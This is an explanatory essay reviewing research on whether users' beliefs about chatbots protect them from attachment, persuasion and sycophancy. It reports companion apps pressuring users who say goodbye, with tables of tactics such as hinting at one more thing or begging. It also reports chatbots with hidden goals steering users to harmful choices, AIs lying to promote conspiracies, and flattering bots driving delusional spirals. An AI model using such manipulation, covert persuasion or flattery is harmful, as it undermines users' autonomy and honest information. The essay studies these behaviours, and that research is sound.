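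However, a user who says that a chatbot is a program may also think that it has become fond of them in its own way. An interviewer who asks whether the chatbot is "real" could miss this, so such cases are weaker evidence against the role of belief than they first appear. They do suggest that many attached users already accept that the chatbot is not human, so a mandatory reminder would give them no new information.

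Accounts from online forums can't establish how common these experiences are, because people with strong feelings about a chatbot are more likely to post about it than people who use it for a week and lose interest. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) analysed posts about Character.AI and found emotional attachment in about 20% of them, more than any other emotional outcome. Some users described grief after a chatbot was deleted or became inaccessible.

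### Are social responses automatic?

Computers Are Social Actors, a theory from the 1990s, may explain how people can be attached to something they call a program. According to the theory, people automatically apply social habits such as politeness and stereotyping to any machine with humanlike cues such as speech, even when they don't believe it has feelings. If this is right, a better mental model should change what users say about chatbots more than how they treat them.

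Kirk and colleagues tested part of this theory by letting participants say goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study, which took extra time. After a month of conversations, 44% did. The odds were half as high among people who had talked with it only once, which implies a rate of roughly 28%. If saying goodbye were an automatic courtesy, it should not depend much on how long people had known the chatbot. People who said goodbye had also reported far more sadness when conversations ended (66 out of 100, against 36). However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to a single conversation or a month of them. The coldest version of the chatbot also received more goodbyes than its manner would suggest, which looks like politeness.

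Most people don't say goodbye to a chatbot unprompted. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched conversations from three chatbots for farewells. Users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% with each of two newer companions. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of some of the longest.

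Kleinert and colleagues' result is also hard to explain by automatic responses alone. If people reacted only to the words on the screen, labelling the AI "human" should not have mattered. Automatic responses seem to explain small courtesies better than closeness, which appears to depend partly on what people think they are talking to.

### Is loneliness behind both?

Lonely people may use chatbots more and also be more inclined to see a mind in them. Belief and dependence would then be correlated because loneliness contributes to both, and correcting the belief would not make people less lonely.

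Loneliness seems to lead people to use chatbots. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a survey that questioned the same people repeatedly. Those who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and after using them more, they tended to feel still more isolated. The survey shows the order of these changes, but something else, such as slowly worsening depression, could have increased both isolation and chatbot use.

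*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) attempts to deal with such differences by matching Reddit users who engaged with AI companions to similar users and comparing how the two groups changed:

effect = (after − before, companion users) − (after − before, similar users).

Companion users' posts came to use more language about loneliness and suicidal ideation, but also to focus more on other people. The subtraction removes stable differences between the groups, but not the effect of a bereavement or break-up that led someone to try a companion.

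The Replika experiment did not support the other half of the explanation, that loneliness makes people see a mind in the chatbot. Loneliness on the first day barely correlated with how humanlike people later found Replika (ρ = 0.03), although with only 78 people in that group, the experiment could have missed a weak link. Wanting company at that moment did predict how humanlike they found it. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that long-term loneliness can make people distrustful and less eager to connect with anyone. They also cite an experiment by Epley and colleagues (2008) in which people who had just heard that they were likely to end up alone attributed more mind to technology, so a need for company can cause the belief.

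A wish for company could therefore explain part of any correlation between belief and dependence. It can't explain the effects in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, because random assignment gave each version of the chatbot a similar mix of lonely and sociable people.

### Pressure at the moment of leaving

The last step is from attachment to giving in to pressure. De Freitas and colleagues studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Five of the apps responded with emotional pressure in 37.4% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The rate was 31% on Replika and 26.5% on Character.AI. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, did not use emotional pressure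 in any of its conversations.

This audit used simulated users, but the researchers then tested the same kinds of replies on people. In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, then said goodbye as instructed. Each received one of six replies at random and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
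|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claims to need the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Every form of pressure kept people chatting longer than the neutral reply did. Such pressure is much closer to manipulation than an honest error is, because the message arrives just as the user tries to leave and works against that intention. But some of the extra messages people sent were attempts to leave. Among 250 people who wrote again after a manipulative reply, about 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% replied politely. One answered the companion's pleas with "You have been more than enough."

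The begging reply relies most on the user believing that the companion has feelings, and it had the smallest effect. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed after any of the replies. Curiosity explained much of the response to the hint, and anger led people to send more messages without staying longer. A user who is certain that a chatbot feels nothing may still want to know what it was about to say, so a correct belief about its mind would give little protection against the hint, which was the most effective tactic.

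The result could be different for someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year. De Freitas and colleagues expect people to feel guilty only in an established relationship, which their participants had no time to form. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, they varied the length of the conversation before the farewell. The hint worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, so it does not require attachment, but the conversations were too short to test what attachment would add.

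These experiments tested only one moderator, conversation length. They measured people's emotions after the farewell, but not whether people thought the companion had feelings or whose interests people thought it served, so the experiments can't show whether either belief changed the effect.

In a final experiment, which comes closer to the question of motives, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a short exchange with a fictional companion app and asked how they would react. People rated all five kinds of pressure as more manipulative than a neutral reply. On a scale from 0 to 100, their intention to stop using the app was 46 after the neutral reply, 70 after the begging and 74 after the description of grabbing the user's arm. After the hint it was 43, no different from neutral. Recognising some manipulation in the hint was apparently not enough to put people off the app, though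 they were only reading about a companion, and leaving a real one in the middle of a conversation is harder.

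## Whether knowing about AI or its bias protects against persuasion

A companion app that begs its user to stay is at least easy to notice. A chatbot that argues for a policy can look the same whether it is giving its best answer or following somebody's instructions to win the user over. What the user already knows may therefore matter more. They might know:

- that the words come from an AI;
- how such an AI works;
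- that this AI is biased, or has instructions to persuade them;
- that it is influencing them at this moment.

Almost everyone who opens a chatbot knows that it is an AI, but they can know this without knowing its hidden instructions. Someone who expects bias may still miss it in a particular answer.

### How persuasive chatbots have become

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further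 than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, likewise attributes chatbots' success in election experiments in four countries to the number of supporting claims, not to psychological manipulation.

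When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Older models were less persuasive than current ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies available by May 2025 and found LLMs and humans about equally persuasive. A belief that protected people from one of those models may not protect them from a current one.

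### Knowing that the source is an AI

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with a chatbot. Experiments mostly find that knowing this doesn't change how much an argument persuades people.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Each person was randomly told that an expert AI model wrote the argument, told that a human policy expert wrote it, or told nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. The AI label made the arguments about 1 point less persuasive than the human label did and 0.1 points more persuasive than no label, and neither difference was statistically significant.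 Older people were a partial exception, since arguments with the AI label persuaded them less than arguments with the human label. Of the people who saw the AI label, 95% believed it.

A study of conversations found the same result. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with an AI that argued against it. The researchers described the AI as either an AI tool or a human expert. People became less confident in their beliefs, with no significant difference between the two descriptions.

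Some earlier experiments did find that people respond less favourably to arguments they believe come from AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from AI. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of an argument are a poor guide to whether it changes their minds.

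One possible reason that AI labels don't reduce persuasion is that they give people no new information. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Opinions shifted by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent one. In every group, 98% or 99% of participants knew afterwards that they had talked with an AI, and 29.5% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label.

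This can't be the whole explanation, because AI authorship was less obvious in the written arguments used in the American experiment. Among people who saw no label, only 31% thought an AI had written the text and 39% thought a human had. Many readers therefore learned something new from the label, and it still made no difference.

### Knowing where the AI comes from

A chatbot's country of origin is more informative than the word "AI", because it hints at whose interests the chatbot serves. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested whether Americans resist a Chinese chatbot more than an American one. The 403 participants talked to either "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's view on either government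 surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

Over three rounds of debate, participants moved from 25 to 36 on a 100-point scale where higher numbers are closer to the AI's position. The chatbot's nationality made no significant difference. The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't recall the chatbot's name and country afterwards, so the remaining participants knew its nationality. They also trusted the Chinese chatbot's honesty and goodwill somewhat less before the conversation, though they thought it equally competent.

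So people can doubt a chatbot's motives and still accept its arguments. But the doubts in this case were mild and rather vague. A Chinese company has no obvious reason to care what Americans think of social media, though it might have one to defend government surveillance. The evidence that nationality made no difference was weaker for surveillance. The Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit no difference than a difference, was only 3.5 for that topic, compared with 14 for social media.

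### When knowing it is an AI lowers resistance

People may even be more open to an argument if they believe an AI is making it. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which Lu and Tormala found that people who thought a message came from an AI were more receptive and less hostile to the opposing side.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) traces a similar effect to the belief that AI is hard to persuade. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with an LLM that argued against their view. Those told that their partner was a chatbot argued back less and were persuaded more than those told it was a person. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had a fixed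 position. People who believed they were talking to a chatbot therefore presumably saw little point in arguing back.

The belief that a chatbot can't be persuaded is close to the truth. A chatbot instructed to argue for evening exercise will keep doing so, however good the user's case for mornings is. But arguing back also reminds people of their own reasons, and they lose this benefit if they don't argue because they see no chance of changing the chatbot's position. An accurate belief about the machine can therefore leave someone easier to persuade.

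These results partly conflict with Boissin and colleagues' finding that describing an AI as a human expert changed nothing. The topic may partly explain the difference. People discussing a conspiracy theory are weighing evidence, which is the same whoever presents it, while a chat about exercise gives them more room to defend a preference. The word "expert" could also have discouraged people from arguing with the supposed human.

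### Knowing how AI works

The main evidence that general knowledge of AI protects people comes from *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 299 Democrats and Republicans used GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants learned about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a marriage that is harder to end. In the other, they divided a city's spare money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services.

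The biased versions influenced people in both tasks, including people from the opposing party. After consulting the conservative version, for instance, Democrats cut education by an average of 5.7% and raised veterans' services by 5.5%.

At the end of the study, participants said whether they knew more or less about AI than the general population. Among Democrats discussing topics that conservatives usually support, the coefficient for knowing more was −0.79 (p = .01). Fisher and colleagues interpret this as a sign that knowledge of AI reduces the influence of bias, and Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* repeats the suggestion that familiarity with AI may protect people.

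The result is much weaker than it sounds. Participants rated their own knowledge, and did so after using the chatbot. Only 49 Democrats claimed to know more than average. Two parties, two kinds of topic and four areas of spending also allowed about twelve tests for an effect. If knowledge had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about an 11% chance (1 − 0.99¹²) of at least one result at p = .01 or below. None of the other tests reached significance, though two came close.

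There is a more basic problem with how the researchers modelled knowledge. They describe adding it as a control variable, which gives

Y = β₀ + β₁L + β₂C + β₃K.

Y is the change in a participant's opinion, and negative values mean a move in the liberal direction. L is 1 for people who used the liberal chatbot, C is 1 for people who used the conservative one, and K is 1 for people who said they knew more about AI. In this model, β₃ = −0.79 means that Democrats with more knowledge tended to move further in the liberal direction, whichever of the three chatbots they used. The liberal chatbot was pushing its users in that same direction. To test for protection, the model would need the products L × K and C × K, which show whether each bias moved knowledgeable people less. Without them, β₃ could reflect either a defence against AI or a tendency of these Democrats to favour liberal positions after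 thinking about the topic.

Fisher and colleagues call the finding a source of hypotheses, not a conclusion. Later, larger experiments have mostly measured something other than knowledge of how AI works. Gallegos and colleagues asked about earlier experience with AI tools only to test whether it changed the effect of the labels, and it did not. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

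AI literacy could also make people easier to persuade. Tully and colleagues found that people who scored higher on tests of AI knowledge thought AI more capable, which might make its arguments seem more credible. Knowing how next-word prediction works also doesn't help a person judge whether the case for covenant marriage is a good one.

### Knowing that this AI is biased

Noticing a chatbot's bias didn't seem to protect participants in Fisher and colleagues' study. Of those who used a biased version, 54% correctly called it biased, and the researchers found no sign that it influenced them less than those who didn't. The statistical model behind this finding has the same flaw described earlier. The finding is also hard to interpret because participants judged the bias afterwards, and resisting the chatbot's advice could have led them to notice it.

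Users would have found it difficult to correct for the bias in any case, because the biased versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral version but emphasised different things. The conservative version talked more about security and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one more about fairness. A user may recognise this slant without knowing which considerations are missing.

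Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, tested whether telling people about an AI's bias protects them from its influence. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, people wrote about a public issue with an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences and favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, people who had used the AI expressed attitudes closer to its position, although most had not noticed the bias or its influence on them. Neither warning people about the bias before they wrote nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift.

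The suggestions had a weaker effect on other participants who read them as ordinary text. According to *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, the information in the suggestions does not fully explain their influence. Part of the effect seems to come from putting the AI's words into one's own essay.

This may also be why the warnings failed. In a conversation, users can recognize the chatbot's argument as someone else's and reject it. Writers who accept a suggested phrase may only be saving some typing, but the finished sentence becomes part of an essay they regard as their own. People work out what they think partly from what they have said and done, and few like to disagree with something they have just written. By this stage the AI's opinions look like the writers' own, so a warning to be careful with them is hard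 to follow. Writers also can't know what they would have written without help, so they can't subtract the AI's contribution.

The comparison with ordinary text supports the idea that writing adds to the influence, but it doesn't show that writing is why a warning fails. To test that, researchers would have to give the same warning to people who only read the suggestions and see whether it protects them better.

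### Knowing what the chatbot wants from the conversation

Warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them does make it less persuasive in conversation. In the British experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a third group saw the AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position to argue for, the use of facts and evidence, and the order to hide its goal. The same chatbot moved this group by 6.3 points, about half as much as the others.

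| What people learned about the chatbot | Average shift towards its position |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| That it is an AI | 13.1 points |
| That it is an AI, and what its instructions are | 6.3 points |

People who had seen the instructions said they argued back more, and they found the conversation more manipulative. They weren't noticeably angrier, and they hadn't stopped taking part, since they wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label. All three groups knew that the chatbot was contacting them for a campaign that supported the policy, so everyone had a hint about its motives, but the explicit instructions still halved the chatbot's effect.

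A much vaguer warning may protect people nearly as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) report two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed political issues with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5, which had instructions to change their views. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that LLMs can make honest mistakes, but can also be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the chatbot would take.

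The warnings reduced the shift by 48% on average. Naming the side made no significant difference, perhaps because people could see it for themselves once the conversation began. General trust in AI did not fall significantly. The 48% is an average of the percentage reductions across topics. The researchers also averaged the reductions in points, which gave about 2 points on a 100-point scale. People without a warning had shifted by about 8 points, so that would be a reduction of roughly a quarter. The benefit seems real, but its size is less certain than the 48% figure alone would imply, because the two averages weight the topics differently.

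Orchinik and Rand call their warning an AI literacy intervention. It teaches very little about how LLMs produce text, but a good deal about how people can use them. It therefore concerns the belief about interests, the only one of the four beliefs with good experimental evidence of protection against political persuasion. Both experiments changed what people knew without changing the chatbot, so they can show that the information caused the difference.

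The British experiment also makes the national-origin result less conclusive. Revealing the instructions had an effect of about 0.25 standard deviations in that experiment, and Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst could rule out only differences larger than 0.28 between the two labels. If distrust of a Chinese chatbot had reduced persuasion by a similar amount, their study might well have missed it.

It is less clear why these warnings succeeded where those about biased writing suggestions failed. People may be readier to resist an AI that was instructed to persuade them, because they see it as an opponent, than one whose bias could be accidental. Being able to reply in a conversation may also have helped. But the experiments also used different topics and AI models, so either explanation could be wrong.

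### Noticing manipulation while it happens

In ordinary use, people don't see a chatbot's instructions, so they have to infer any hidden goal from the conversation. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical situations, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial situations, the harmful options were products that were excessive, made the buyer dependent or did not exist. In the emotional situations, they were bad ways of coping, such as self-blame. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI and rated them again.

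The researchers told one AI to help the user and gave another a hidden goal of steering the user towards a harmful option. A third had the same hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt.

| | Helpful AI | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: found the AI helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
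| Financial: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: found the AI helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Emotional: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, but the effect size in its results matches the figures in the table. With either set of figures, the hidden goal did a lot of harm, and most participants exposed to it thought the AI had helped them. The study is unusually relevant because this is manipulation in the strict sense, although participants had no money at stake.

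More people noticed a hidden motive when the AI also used tactics, at least in the financial situations, but participants chose harmful options about as often. Noticing may not help, or the tactics may have made the AI more persuasive but also made its motive easier to notice, so that the two effects cancelled out. Deciding between these interpretations would require comparing people who noticed with people who didn't, and even that wouldn't show whether the suspicion came before the resistance. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask directly about hidden motives, so some people may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

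Greater trust in AI was associated with more harmful financial choices, though the association was not quite statistically significant (p = .09). Low self-esteem was a clearer predictor of these choices. People who doubt their own judgment have a reason to defer to an AI even if they understand accurately what it is.

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, researchers showed 34 participants eleven situations, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants readily recognised replies that broke a strong norm, such as a chatbot posing as an authority. They also noticed commercial agendas, intrusive questions and unfounded agreement. They more often missed politeness, flattery and long-windedness, which resemble a helpful chatbot's ordinary behaviour. They were especially likely to miss these when concentrating on a task or doubting their own judgment.

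A person's idea of normal chatbot behaviour can therefore keep them from noticing manipulation. If they expect every chatbot to be warm and wordy, they may not notice when those traits serve someone else's purpose. Participants also saw the two replies side by side, so they probably noticed more than they would have in an actual chat.

Most participants said they would resist replies they considered deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred them because they were comforting, convenient or entertaining. The study can't show how common this is, because it had only 34 participants, who described their reactions to prepared examples. But it suggests that some people would keep using a chatbot that flatters them even after they realize what it is doing.

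### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Covert persuasion may be less effective outside the laboratory. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

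The difference between open and covert persuasion could come entirely from how much argument people encountered, so it isn't evidence that people resist covert persuasion better. In the open conversation, the chatbot could argue about the policy from start to finish. The hidden arguments depended on users raising the subject, which someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails may rarely do. The results also don't suggest that knowing about AI protected users, because the covert influence was so small that there was little for such knowledge to reduce.

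Knowing that a chatbot is trying to persuade them makes people less susceptible, but not immune. In the open conversation, people moved a long way although the chatbot was plainly arguing with them, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants moved 6 points after reading the chatbot's instructions.

The size of the threat also depends on how often such conversations happen. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly finds little evidence that the strong effects in studies have carried over to the real world. But many users ask chatbots for advice on purchases and personal conflicts, and in those cases the users themselves raise the subject on which a chatbot could manipulate them.

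### Should knowledge protect people from good arguments?

So far, a smaller change of opinion has counted as protection. That makes sense for the harmful choices in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, but not when a chatbot offers a true and relevant fact. Users should take such a fact into account even if they know it came from an AI.

Some of these changes in belief do seem to be responses to good evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) concludes that conversations with AI weaken conspiracy beliefs mainly by supplying relevant, well-reasoned counterevidence. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that the effect disappeared when researchers told a chatbot to persuade people without such evidence. The failure of AI labels to reduce persuasion then looks less worrying, because people may have been judging the argument rather than its source.

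Knowing the chatbot's goal, by contrast, matters even if every claim is true. Suppose that 100 true points bear on a policy, 40 in favour and 60 against. A balanced answer that mentioned 30 of them would contain about 12 in favour and 18 against. A chatbot instructed to support the policy could give 30 points in favour and none against. A user who took this for a balanced selection would think the case was overwhelming, while one who knew about the instructions could still learn from each point but would have no reason to be impressed by their number or by the lack of objections. This correction is useful because current chatbots are so persuasive due to the number of claims they make. It would also justify some of the resistance that the warnings produced.

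False claims are harder to guard against, because knowing that an AI can lie doesn't help a user tell which of its claims are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM that argued either for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief as well as lower it, and arguing for the truth gave no consistent advantage. People who talked with the promoting AI rated it as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who talked with the debunking AI. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost uncorrelated with how many of the claims were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

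In signal detection terms, the warnings raised people's threshold for accepting the chatbot's case, but nobody has shown that they improved discrimination, the ability to tell sound arguments from misleading ones. If a sound argument and a misleading one each moved people by 12 points, a warning that cut both effects to 6 would make people harder to persuade but no better at judging arguments. A better warning would leave the sound argument's effect at 12 and bring the misleading one's down towards 0. Orchinik and Rand chose political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so their results can't distinguish between these outcomes. A study could do so by giving the same warning to people who talk with Costello and colleagues' two chatbots, one that promotes a conspiracy theory and one that debunks it.

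Costello and colleagues made chatbots far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories by instructing them to use only accurate information. This change affected the misleading argument in particular, and it protects users whatever they believe about AI, as long as the person who writes the chatbot's instructions wants to protect them.

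## Flattering chatbots and false beliefs: what a correct mental model can prevent

A sycophantic chatbot, like one instructed to persuade, can mislead users with selected facts, but it picks facts that support whatever the user already thinks. Over a long conversation, this can produce a delusional spiral, in which the user grows increasingly confident in a false belief, such as having made a great mathematical discovery.

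Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled conversations with flattering chatbots mathematically. The user's mental model of the chatbot is a separate term in their equations, so one can make it right or wrong and calculate how the outcome changes. Most of the damage in the simulations happens to users who reason perfectly from a wrong belief about the chatbot, although the title suggests more generally that perfect reasoning is no protection.

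### One round of conversation

The user is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulations the true answer is "safe", and the user starts out at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous voices that view 70% of the time.
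2. The bot draws k pieces of evidence, which one can think of as the day's headlines.
3. The bot reports one of them. An impartial reply is a headline picked at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever report would most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

In terms of odds, the last step is

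new odds = old odds × P′(report | dangerous) / P′(report | safe),

where the odds are the probability of "dangerous" divided by the probability of "safe". The mark on P′ shows that these probabilities come from the user's mental model of the bot, which may differ from how the bot really works. The fraction π of replies that are sycophantic runs from 0 to 1. Chandra and colleagues simulated one kind of bot that may invent evidence when it flatters, and a factual kind that only selects among true headlines.

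### The same reports, opposite conclusions

In the simulations, the bot draws two headlines per round (k = 2). Each is alarming with probability 2/5 if vaccines are safe and 3/5 if they are dangerous. Two hypothetical users, Nora and Ivan, both keep telling a factual but always flattering bot that vaccines are dangerous. Nora thinks the bot is impartial, and Ivan knows its strategy.

For Nora, an alarming report multiplies the odds of "dangerous" by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5, and a reassuring one multiplies them by 2/3. Starting from even odds, she passes 99% confidence after hearing 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones. 99% confidence means odds of 99 to 1, and 1.5¹² is about 130.

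Ivan knows that the bot reports an alarming headline whenever at least one of the two headlines is alarming. This happens with probability 1 − (2/5)² = 21/25 if vaccines are dangerous and 1 − (3/5)² = 16/25 if they are safe, so an alarming report multiplies his odds that vaccines are dangerous by only 21/16, or about 1.3. He hears a reassuring report only when both headlines are reassuring, so it counts as two pieces of evidence and multiplies those odds by (2/3)² = 4/9.

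Vaccines are in fact safe, so 64% of the reports are alarming and 36% reassuring. The average change per round in the logarithm of the odds is

Nora: 0.64 × ln(1.5) + 0.36 × ln(2/3) ≈ +0.11

Ivan: 0.64 × ln(21/16) + 0.36 × ln(4/9) ≈ −0.12.

After 44 rounds, they have typically heard roughly 28 alarming reports and 16 reassuring ones. Nora is 99.2% sure that vaccines are dangerous, while Ivan is 99.5% sure that they are safe. Ivan learns faster than he would from an impartial bot (−0.08 per round) because he can infer something about both headlines from each report.

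If the bot may invent evidence and always flatters, it reports whatever suits the user, and the report is equally likely whether vaccines are safe or not. Ivan then multiplies his odds by 1 and stays at 50%, so he avoids the false belief but doesn't learn whether vaccines are safe.

In the full simulation, users don't voice the same view every time, so early luck matters. When Nora is 50% confident in the false view, a factual flatterer gives her as many reassuring reports on average as an impartial bot would. Above about 71% confidence, she voices the false view so often that most of the reports she hears are alarming. Hearing three more alarming reports than reassuring ones at the start is enough to take her past this point.

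### How often simulated users go wrong

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted the users who at any point became at least 99% confident in the falsehood. They compared naive users like Nora with informed users, who know how the bot flatters but have to work out how often from its replies.

| User's model of the bot | What the bot may report | Users who reach 99% confidence in the falsehood | Values of π at which sycophancy significantly raises this share |
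|---|---|---|---|
| Always impartial | True or invented evidence | Up to 50% | 0.1 and above |
| Always impartial | True evidence only | Up to about 15% | 0.1 and above |
| Possibly sycophantic | True or invented evidence | Below 1.5% | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Possibly sycophantic | True evidence only | Below 1.5% | 0.2 and above |

The 15% figure is calculated from the model's rules for a bot that always flatters. The 1.5% figure is the top of the scale on the paper's charts for informed users, according to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*. The charts for naive users go up to 60%, so bars of similar height in the two sets represent very different risks. The 50% in the headline applies only to naive users of a bot that flatters in every reply and may invent its evidence.

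Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, rebuilt the model and found a similar contrast between naive and informed users. After 50 rounds with a bot that flattered 80% of the time, 44.5% of naive users were at least 99% confident in the falsehood. Among informed users, that share stayed below 0.2% at every level of sycophancy.

Sycophancy did more harm than random error. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that invents evidence without regard to the user's opinion, and it misled naive users less often than the sycophantic bot because its mistakes did not reinforce what they had just said. The exception was informed users facing a bot that flattered them in 80% or more of its replies. They quickly caught that bot, but had trouble recognising one that made things up at random.

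### Why a correct model limits the damage

A perfect reasoner who has a correct model of the bot and starts with an even belief has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% confident in the falsehood, however cleverly the bot selects its evidence. Suppose 1,000 such users live in a world where vaccines are dangerous and 1,000 in a world where they are safe. Because their model is correct, at least 99 in every 100 users who ever become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous must be right. Only the 1,000 users in the first world can be right, so at most about 10 of the 1,000 in the second can be wrong, or roughly 1 in 99.

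The informed users in the simulations don't know π in advance and start by treating every value as equally likely. For them, the limit applies to the average over all values of π, but the share at any one value can be somewhat higher.

This is compatible with Chandra and colleagues' claim that informed users remain vulnerable, by which they mean that a sycophantic bot deludes a larger share of users than an impartial one does. With 10,000 conversations per setting, they can detect a difference of a fraction of a percentage point. Even an honest source misleads some people by chance. A user who correctly trusts an impartial bot has a (2/3)¹² chance, or about 0.8%, of eventually hearing 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones.

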